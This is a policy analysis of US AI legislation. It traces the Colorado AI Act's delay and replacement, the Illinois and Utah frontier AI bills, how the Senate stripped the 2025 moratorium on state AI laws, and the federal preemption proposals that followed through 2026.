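The legislature did not change the law in its 2025 regular session. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader who had sponsored the 2024 law, introduced a bill to narrow it, SB 25-318, then asked a committee to kill the bill when he could not get agreement. In May, Polis and other state leaders called for a delay, but a late attempt to pass one also failed.

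Polis then used his power to call a special session, bringing legislators back in August 2025 mainly to deal with a budget shortfall, and put the AI law on the agenda. They still could not agree on a rewrite, so they moved the start date to 30 June 2026. A new date was easier to agree on than the content of the law, since each side could hope for a better deal the following year. The delay was also a concession to businesses, which gained five more months without the new duties.

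Legislators finally replaced the law in 2026. Rodriguez was again the lead Senate sponsor, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties. The House passed the bill 57 to 6 on 9 May (PPC Land (2026)). Polis signed it five days later, as one of his first bills after the session ended, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

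Colorado's new law focuses on notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026). It applies where automated tools "materially influence" an important decision. Under the 2024 law, a college that used software to rank applicants would have had to manage the risk of discrimination before anyone complained. The new law puts more emphasis on telling applicants about the software and giving them a way to challenge its results. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026)).

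By May 2026, supporters of the 2024 law had less to lose from its repeal than a year earlier. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. No court had decided whether the law was valid. As an illustration, suppose strictness is scored on a scale where having no law is 0, the replacement is 3, the old law is 6 and the sponsor's ideal is 8. Accepting the replacement means a certain loss of 5 for the sponsor. Keeping the old law means a loss of 2 if it survives and 8 if it falls, so the sponsor should accept the replacement if the old law is more likely than not to fall. A sponsor might therefore help repeal a law they still prefer to its replacement.

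The legislature therefore worked as a veto point against repeal for about two years. The governor and much of industry wanted changes, but got them only when the law's main sponsor agreed. However, the 2024 duties never took effect, so the veto point did much more to protect the sponsors' bargaining position than to protect job applicants.

### Frontier bills in Illinois, Utah and Michigan

The Illinois House passed the state's frontier AI bill, SB 315, by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, and Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, indicated beforehand that he would sign it (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's emergency management agency will administer it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

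Illinois enacted the requirement for annual outside audits that had failed in California and New York. By 2026 California already required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so Illinois legislators could add audits without making those companies start from scratch.

In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. It would have required large developers to plan for safety, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and it included safeguards for children. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), noted that the bill would not have created a regulator or allowed private lawsuits.

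Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in February that the White House was pressing Fiefia to drop the bill. The White House's memo *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), dated 12 February, said in a single sentence that the bill was "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo went to the state Senate majority leader, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, which also reported that White House officials urged Fiefia in several conversations to abandon the bill. Sacks was the White House's AI adviser.

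The White House gave little explanation. The bill's Senate sponsor, Republican Michael McKell, said officials had raised national security concerns, but did not explain them when KUER (2026) asked. A White House official told NPR (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026) that the White House had never told a state it could not protect children, but did not address the memo. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had exempted child safety, so the administration may have objected mainly to the duties on frontier developers.

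More than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump on 3 March, asking him to ease the pressure on Utah and other states (Mintz, *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). Utah's session ended days later without HB 286 becoming law. News From The States reported in its headline that the White House had blocked the bill, which is plausible because Republicans controlled the legislature and had reason to avoid a fight with a Republican president. But bills often run out of time in Utah's 45-day session, and no legislative leader is on record as having dropped HB 286 because of the memo.

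The memo also differed from an ordinary veto threat. Hochul threatened a veto to get specific changes, and Lamont eventually told Maroney what he would accept. The White House called HB 286 unfixable, which gave Fiefia nothing to negotiate over. A president has no formal veto over a state bill, so the administration depended on state leaders to do what it wanted.

In June 2025, Michigan Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced HB 4668, a frontier AI bill that would require safety protocols from large developers. It had not become law when Illinois enacted SB 315 a year later.

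### Party, type of bill and stage

The table sets out the six main cases.

| Bill | Subject | Governor's party | What stopped or changed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 2094 | AI in important decisions | Republican | Veto | No law |
| Connecticut SB 2 | AI in important decisions | Democratic | Veto threats; no House vote | Narrower law in 2026 |
| Texas HB 1709 | AI in important decisions | Republican | Sponsor replaced it after industry complaints | Narrower law in 2025 |
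| Colorado SB 24-205 | AI in important decisions | Democratic | Legislature, after signature | Delay, then a narrower law |
| Utah HB 286 | Frontier models and child safety | Republican | Stalled in the legislature, under White House pressure | No law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models | Democratic | Nothing | Law |

A governor's party does little to explain their objections to AI bills. Lamont and Polis, both Democrats, raised much the same concerns about innovation and the burden on business as Youngkin, a Republican. Party may matter more for how a governor acts on those concerns. Youngkin vetoed a bill from a legislature controlled by the other party, while Lamont, whose own party controlled the legislature, could rely on the House speaker to keep the bill off his desk. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though his party controlled the legislature, so this is at most a tendency.

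The type of bill seems to matter more. None of the four bills on AI in important decisions took effect as first written. Such bills affect employers, lenders and schools in every district, while a frontier law applies to a handful of very large companies. One Connecticut senator objected in 2024 that the state would be asking "every business that has 50 or more employees" about its software. Legislators had less reason to expect such complaints about SB 315. But a narrow target was not enough for SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, both of which would have banned unreasonably dangerous releases. Illinois succeeded with a bill that required companies to publish, report and undergo audits.

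Six cases can show that a method of stopping a bill works, but not how often anyone uses it. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Illinois and Utah had governors of different parties, and only Utah's leaders had much reason to care what a Republican White House thought. Connecticut offers a better comparison because Lamont, Maroney and Ritter held the same posts throughout. Maroney's bill succeeded after he dropped the impact assessments and added the governor's proposals, which suggests its contents mattered. But by 2026, several Republicans who had worried about regulating too early were also ready to vote for it.

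## How the Senate rejected the 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to suspend almost all state AI laws for ten years. They put a moratorium on enforcing the laws into President Trump's budget bill, which they planned to pass without Democratic votes. The House approved the bill, but the Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July.

### What the House passed

The House Energy and Commerce Committee took up the moratorium on 13 May. According to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025), the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, said the language came from members of the House AI task force and Jay Obernolte, later a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. S&P Global reported that Obernolte argued Congress should regulate AI because so much of its use crosses state lines, and that entrepreneurs would suffer most without a moratorium.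 He also cited the support of Colorado's Governor Polis, who had signed the state's AI Act a year earlier. Polis reportedly liked the idea but wanted a shorter moratorium.

Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee tried to delete the moratorium and lost. The committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) records that members rejected all three amendments to that part of the bill by 29 votes to 24, then approved the part by the same margin. IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* notes that the House Budget Committee voted against the whole budget bill on 16 May. Republican leaders soon revived it, and the full House passed it on 22 May by 215 to 214.

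The House text, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still pass such laws. A later Senate draft defined "automated decision system" broadly, including statistical software whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision, which would cover many ordinary credit scores.

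The moratorium would still have let states charge reasonable fees, enforce laws that made AI easier to adopt, and enforce laws that treated AI like other systems doing a comparable job. Under the last exemption, a general ban on deceptive business practices could still have applied to a chatbot, as the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. Shortly before the House vote, Republicans added an exemption for laws with criminal penalties and limited the moratorium to AI "entered into interstate commerce", according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

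It was hard to predict how courts would apply these exemptions. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, thought one of them could reasonably be read to protect California's privacy law, but warned in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) that nobody could count on judges to agree.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published the committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, which lists laws at risk. They include Colorado's AI Act, California's AB 2013, bans on rent-setting algorithms, and provisions in 17 states' privacy laws that let people opt out of automated profiling. Under Cantwell's reading, a state could still prosecute someone for spreading an AI-generated sexual image of a real person, but the person depicted might lose the right to sue.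 Cantwell opposed the moratorium, so she had reason to read it broadly, and the summary describes some of these effects as only possible.

The list contains no frontier law, because no state had one yet. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act both eventually placed duties specifically on developers of AI models, so the exemption for general laws probably would not have covered them.

### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

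Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) points out that they would have needed at least seven Democratic votes to end debate on an ordinary bill. Budget reconciliation let them avoid this requirement. Under that procedure, Congress adopts a budget resolution directing committees to draft changes to spending, taxes or the debt limit. Senate rules cap debate time on the resulting bill, so opponents cannot filibuster it, and a simple majority can pass it.

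The Byrd rule, in section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act, limits what senators can pass through budget reconciliation. Any senator can object that a provision is "extraneous" to the budget. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, the provision comes out of the bill unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule. The presiding officer normally follows the advice of the non-partisan Senate parliamentarian, who at the time was Elizabeth MacDonough. The parties usually argue their cases to the parliamentarian in advance and rewrite or drop any provisions that fail.

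A provision can be extraneous because it doesn't affect spending or revenue, or because its effect on them is "merely incidental" to its real purpose. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised that a higher minimum wage failed this test, even though official estimates showed it would change the budget substantially, as the law professor Gabriel Weil recalled in Lawfare. A provision that doesn't directly affect the budget can still be allowed if it is a necessary term or condition of one that does.

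Obernolte relied on this exception. The House bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with AI, and he argued that the moratorium was needed to "safeguard" that investment. Weil (2025) replied in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that it "strains credulity" to call a decade of nationwide preemption a necessary condition of that spending. Weil had the better argument, since the department could buy and run new software whether or not Colorado enforced its AI Act.

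### Cruz ties the moratorium to broadband money

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version on 5 June. States would have to pause AI regulation to receive federal money through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, rather than face a ban on enforcement everywhere. BEAD pays states to extend internet access and already had $42.45 billion, to which Cruz's text added $500 million for AI infrastructure.

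The change was meant to satisfy the Byrd rule. Deciding which states qualify for a grant directly concerns federal spending, while limiting what Colorado may enforce has little to do with the budget. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) describes the redraft as an attempt to avoid the objection that would probably have removed the House version.

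It was unclear how much money a state would risk by regulating AI. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) described the condition as applying only to the new $500 million, while other accounts described it as covering the whole broadband programme. Divided equally among 50 states, the new money would come to $10 million each, which a state determined to regulate AI could easily turn down. The existing money would come to about $850 million each, which would be hard to turn down.

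MacDonough cleared Cruz's text on the weekend of 21 June, so the moratorium would not need 60 votes. She reopened her review after Democrats pressed the question about the older money. On 27 June she advised that the provision complied with the Byrd rule only if its conditions applied to the new $500 million, according to a Democratic announcement reported in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

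Cruz's office said the text already worked this way. Cantwell's office disagreed, and the wording gave it good reason to. The government had already committed the older BEAD money to the states, but the states still needed federal approval to spend it on broadband. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* explains that if a state accepted any of the new money and then broke the moratorium, the Commerce Department could also take back the older grant. A state that accepted $10 million in new money could therefore put hundreds of millions in older funding at risk.

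Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought a court would most likely read the text that way. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) also identified a problem that MacDonough did not appear to have ruled on. The text barred states that took the money from enforcing their AI laws, but did not specify that losing the money was the only penalty. Courts had read similar words in the Airline Deregulation Act as allowing companies to sue, so an AI company could probably have asked a judge to block a state law. Arnold and Bullock argued that a right for outsiders to sue the state, unlike a promise by the state, is not a condition of a grant.

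### The vote arithmetic

MacDonough's approval changed how many senators it took to stop the moratorium. The table assumes that all 100 senators vote.

| Route | Votes needed to keep the moratorium | Votes needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill facing a filibuster | 60 | 41 |
| Budget bill, if the moratorium broke the Byrd rule | 60 | 41 |
| Budget bill, facing an amendment to remove the moratorium | 50 | 51 |

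The 47 non-Republican senators could have blocked an ordinary bill alone, but to amend the budget bill they needed four Republicans. Three would have produced a 50–50 tie, and an amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it. An airport safety amendment by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, failed 50–50 that same night (Congressional Record, 2025).

That night, senators voted 54 to 46 to waive a different budget rule for a proposed tax deduction for schoolteachers and home educators, but the proposal failed because the waiver needed 60 votes. If MacDonough had ruled against the moratorium, its supporters would also have needed 60 votes.

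Republican senators also had some bargaining power over the budget bill as a whole. It passed 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Three Republicans must therefore have voted against it, and a fourth no vote would have defeated it. Party leaders trying to pass Trump's tax cuts by 4 July had little reason to risk them for an AI provision that some of their own members disliked.

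### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic in the Senate. In 2024 her state, home to Nashville's music industry, had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from unauthorised imitation, including by AI. Blackburn also sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that had not become law.

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a weaker version of the moratorium. It cut the pause to five years and let states keep enforcing some kinds of law, including those on child safety online, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, images and voices. But these laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

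That condition threatened the protection Blackburn had negotiated. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary published that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out that a comma separated the condition from the list before it, which suggested that the condition applied to every item. The ELVIS Act's costs would fall almost entirely on AI companies, so a company could easily call them disproportionate. Arnold and Bullock concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely remain unprotected.

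Supporters read the amendment more generously. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the amendment only gave examples of exempt general laws. But the earlier draft had exempted general laws without the new burden test. The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, therefore considered the compromise "dangerously worse" in one respect, according to a collection of statements published by the Senate Commerce Committee. It feared that companies could escape even long-standing common law, the rules judges have developed on matters such as negligence.

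By Monday, a coalition of more than 130 groups had attacked the compromise for making states prove that child-safety laws did not burden AI too much. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to delete the whole provision. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise. In a statement reported by Axios (2025), she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones on children's safety and online privacy.

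Blackburn then joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Congressional Record lists Republican Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a cosponsor, and EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) also credits Republican Susan Collins of Maine.

The Senate took up the moratorium after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, during an all-night session of votes on amendments. Cruz said that the deal had been "set to pass" a few hours earlier and that Trump had called it "terrific". He then withdrew it. He said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted.

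Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead. The amendment, which removed the new $500 million and the conditions attached to it, passed 99 to 1. On 3 July, Congress gave final approval to the budget bill without the moratorium, and Trump signed it the next day.

### Why 99 to 1 overstates the opposition

The vote rejected the moratorium, but it is weak evidence of how many senators had opposed it the day before. Some accounts still treat it as a measure of what senators thought. Markey said it sent "a clear message" (CNN, 2025), and the law article *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls it "a clear rejection" of the moratorium.

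Cruz, who had written the provision and defended it minutes earlier, voted to remove it. By then the compromise had collapsed and he had offered to accept Blackburn's amendment without a recorded vote. A Republican who still favoured a moratorium could no longer save it by voting no, and would only have gone on record against child-safety laws and their own state's governor.

The one vote against the amendment is also hard to interpret. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that it came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed Trump's wider budget bill, but does not give his reason. He may have supported the moratorium, or he may not have wanted to make the budget bill easier to pass.

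Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, said "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived". Cruz claimed the deal would have "passed easily". He had an interest in blaming Blackburn, but the number of public opponents makes his claim plausible. IAPP counted Blackburn among four Republican senators who had vocally opposed the moratorium from the start. Those four and the 47 Democrats and independents made 51 votes, just enough to remove it. Without Blackburn, the public opponents would have had 50.

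Other Republicans may have opposed the moratorium without saying so publicly. *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cautions that nobody knows what would have happened if Blackburn had kept to the deal. The vote is good evidence that at least four Republicans were willing to remove the moratorium, but it is not good evidence that the other 49 objected to preemption. Republicans in Congress revived the idea later that year.

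### What changed Republican minds

Many groups campaigned against the moratorium, including unions, churches, consumer advocates and writers. Democrats were united against it, so opponents needed to persuade at least four Republicans to defeat it.

Republican state officials probably had the most influence. A bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general had opposed the House text by 21 May (Gorecki, Chun and Singer 2025, *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI Laws*). Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, formerly Trump's press secretary, then led a letter to Congress that a majority of Republican governors signed. Republican senators find such a letter harder to dismiss than one from a union or a Democratic governor.

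Blackburn's floor speech supports this explanation. She regretted that she and Cruz had not found language to protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general and worried members of the House. Cruz instead blamed opponents including Newsom, the Chinese government and a teachers' union leader. Brown and O'Brien noted that he did not mention the Republican officials. His list may have helped him attack Democrats, but it doesn't explain why Republicans abandoned him.

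These officials were defending state laws as well as the principle of federalism. States had enacted dozens of AI laws in 2024 and 2025, and Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' laws. This helps explain why members of a party that often dislikes regulation opposed a deregulatory measure. A senator could favour light rules for AI and still object to Congress cancelling Tennessee's AI laws.

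Child-safety and creators' groups mattered mainly because Blackburn cared about the same issues. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity". When Blackburn made a deal, advocates quickly found the gap in its protections for children and artists, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Their timing mattered because she had already shown she would accept a moratorium that protected both.

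Cruz's use of broadband (BEAD) money got the moratorium past the parliamentarian, but it also gave rural states a reason to fear losing grants they were counting on. Axios reported that the tactic "backfired" as groups warned that the full $42 billion was at risk. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, blames the defeat largely on drafting flaws and the effort to fit the reconciliation rules. Those flaws made it easier to organise opposition, although the Republican governors would probably have objected to a well-drafted ban too. In his December 2025 executive order, Trump also used BEAD money as leverage against state AI laws.

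Another weakness of the moratorium was that there were no federal rules to replace the state laws. Blackburn told the Senate that it had repeatedly failed to legislate on new technology while the states had acted. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares the fight to the long dispute over online privacy, in which disagreement about preemption had defeated recent federal bills. Blackburn treated the failure of those bills as a reason to oppose preempting state AI laws.

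Supporters of the moratorium were powerful but could not overcome these objections. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Cruz in May that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. That was a reasonable argument for a national standard, which Cruz was not proposing.

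Even if the moratorium had survived the Senate, the House might have rejected it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, and some members of the hard-right House Freedom Caucus had spoken out against it. The final budget bill passed the House 218 to 214, so it would have failed on a tie if two members had switched from yes to no. It is uncertain whether any of the moratorium's critics would have voted against Trump's main bill over AI, but their objections gave Senate leaders another reason to drop the provision.

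### The small part played by frontier AI

Some opponents worried about the risks of advanced AI. Brown and O'Brien list AI safety advocates among the critics, and Greene celebrated the vote by writing that "humans are safe for now", according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). But Greene sat in the House, and Republican senators' public arguments were mostly about children, artists, deepfakes, jobs and states' rights.

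Even some groups concerned with frontier AI emphasised other subjects. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which later pressed for changes to the FRONTIER Act, published *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025), a paper on the state laws at risk. Only one of its five categories of law, transparency and accountability for developers and deployers, comes close to frontier regulation. The others include children's online safety and governments' own use of AI. The paper examined only laws that states had already enacted, so this emphasis was partly unavoidable. It may also have been good tactics, because a law protecting Nashville singers was more likely to win Blackburn's vote than a hypothetical law on biological weapons.

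Safety advocates may have helped to organise the opposition without making catastrophic risk its main message. Their contribution is hard to judge from public statements. Blackburn's compromise is better evidence of what the decisive votes depended on. It made exceptions for children and performers but not for laws on catastrophic risk, and it still covered state laws regulating AI models, as News From The States reported.

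For about a day, the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic in the Senate was willing to accept a five-year pause on frontier AI regulation in any state that took the money.

The timing of the defeat nevertheless helped supporters of frontier AI laws. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later, and the House's version of the moratorium would have let California pass that law but not enforce it until 2035.

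The compromise that Blackburn and Cruz negotiated was a much smaller threat to frontier laws than the House's flat ban, at least if its conditions reached only the new $500 million, as MacDonough required. California could have refused its share and enforced SB 53 anyway, and New York could have done the same with the RAISE Act. States with less money or less interest in AI safety might have taken the grant and given up the option of writing a frontier law until 2030. Even if accepting the new money had also put older broadband grants at risk, refusing it would still have been safer for a state that wanted to regulate. Cruz had already removed the flat ban from the Senate's bill by early June, when he rewrote the provision to satisfy the Byrd rule.

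## Preemption bills in Congress after July 2025

Within months of the Senate's 99–1 vote, Republican leaders in Congress were looking for another bill to attach preemption to. They tried the annual defence bill first. Unlike the moratorium, most proposals in 2026 included federal duties on developers in exchange for displacing state laws. None had become law by the end of November 2026.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal duties offered | Where it stopped |
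|---|---|---|---|
| Defence bill, late 2025 | AI laws generally; no agreed text | None agreed | Leaders dropped it in December |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Laws on frontier developers' catastrophic risks; most laws on digital replicas | Duty of care, risk protocols, federal testing | Discussion draft |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and other "unduly" burdensome laws | Mainly child safety; no new regulator | Advice to Congress |
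| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, outside verification, incident reports | Discussion draft; sponsors rewrote its frontier provisions |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Transparency, auditing and incident-reporting rules on catastrophic risk | Similar duties, in three tiers | House committees |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks, September 2026 | State AI laws; extent unsettled | Duty of care; power to block releases | No agreement |

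### The defence bill

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Trump supported the plan.

Sponsors of preemption want to attach it to the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and few members want to explain a vote against it. A senator who values the defence bill at +10 and preemption at −4 would vote against preemption alone but for a package worth +6. Leaders also settle the final text in private, and both chambers usually vote on it without further amendments. An opponent then can't force a separate vote on preemption the way Blackburn did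 in July 2025.

But opponents get several chances to remove a provision before that vote. The armed services leaders who negotiate the bill generally accept unrelated provisions only if the senior members of the committees responsible for the subject agree. For AI, those members included Democrats such as Cantwell. Senators can also filibuster the bill, so Republicans needed Democratic votes. And leaders who must finish a bill by the end of the year have good reason to drop anything that might delay it. Attaching a proposal to a must-pass bill therefore works best when opposition is mild, which was not the case for preemption.

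*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Republican leaders dropped the provision in early December. Some Republicans had suggested letting states keep laws that protect children or prevent fraud, and the White House was considering a weaker version of the block. There was no agreed text, so it was unclear which state laws the compromise would have preserved. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws days after the provision was dropped.

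Senators tried to add another AI measure, an antitrust exemption, to the next defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that the effort had gained importance as the debate over AI safety grew. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so an exemption could make it easier for AI companies to coordinate on safety, but it would not by itself displace state AI laws.

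### Blackburn and the White House

Blackburn, who had led the Republican opposition to the moratorium in the Senate, released her own preemption draft in March 2026. It followed her 2025 position that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones. The draft would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, require the largest developers to have protocols for catastrophic risks, and add children's online safety rules. In exchange, it would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and most state laws on digital replicas, which imitate a person's voice or appearance.

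Two days later, the White House published its own recommendations. It wanted Congress to stop states regulating AI development, which it considered inherently interstate, and to stop them penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. States would keep general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection, and control over where companies build data centres. The White House did not want Congress to create a new AI regulator and did not ask for the safety frameworks or incident reports that California already required. For frontier developers, its plan was therefore closer to the 2025 moratorium than to Blackburn's draft.

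Obernolte preferred to carry out the White House's plan through several bills instead of one, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. But his proposal with Trahan gave developers many more duties than the White House had suggested.

### How Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their bill

The June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated what happened at or after deployment. That distinction is hard to apply. A ban on chatbots discussing suicide methods with children concerns deployment, but a rule requiring companies to train their models to refuse such conversations could count as regulating development.

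In exchange, outside verifiers would check large developers twice a year, and violations of the safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could enforce the federal frontier safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would receive $100 million a year for three years.

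The draft pleased few of the groups it was meant to bring together. NetChoice supported the general effort but thought the audits were too aggressive and might expose trade secrets. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Labour and civil society groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI joked that the draft was a true compromise because "everyone hates it". The institute advised against passing it, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

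The sponsors narrowed the preemption before introducing the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. The new version left child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing to the states, according to Representative Trahan's office. The changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft. But in September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described the bill as preempting laws on AI development, and reported that preemption had made it unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates.

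The difference between the versions matters for laws like the one Newsom vetoed. A state ban on unreasonably dangerous releases might survive under the July text because it is not a rule about transparency, auditing or incident reporting. A developer could still argue in court that the ban obstructed the federal scheme.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and an original cosponsor of the bill, called it "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass and get the president's signature, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office. In September, Trump gave little indication that he would sign such a bill, writing that the only "guardrails" AI needed were a strong and smart president.

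### The Senate talks

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was meanwhile negotiating with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, recounts some of the terms, which Reuters learned from people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

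Senior Republicans were now discussing federal versions of provisions that Newsom and Hochul, both Democrats, had rejected. But the extent of the government's power was still undecided, and the senators had not published a text.

They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. By late September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

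Cruz chaired the committee and Republicans held most of its seats, so they could probably have approved a bill there alone. But a party-line bill would have needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster on the floor, which gave Cruz a reason to look for Democratic support first. Even Klobuchar's agreement might not have been enough, because Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was outside the talks and opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

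### Safety bills that did not get a vote

Some members of Congress wanted to restrain developers without displacing state laws. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a programme at the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. Developers that deployed such a system without taking part in the programme would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

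A year later, the two senators were still asking congressional leaders to hold a vote. In a letter obtained by Axios, they argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited recent hacking by AI agents (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally. The bill would make such testing a legal requirement, so a later president could not simply stop it.

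In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas proposed requiring powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch". Their bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut models down. It did not reach the floor before the election either.

In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on these bills before a recess that lasted until after Election Day, even though several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly that the companies' products might threaten human survival. Johnson thought the companies could "self-regulate". Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Several Senate Republicans told Roll Call that AI regulation barely came up at their policy lunch that week.

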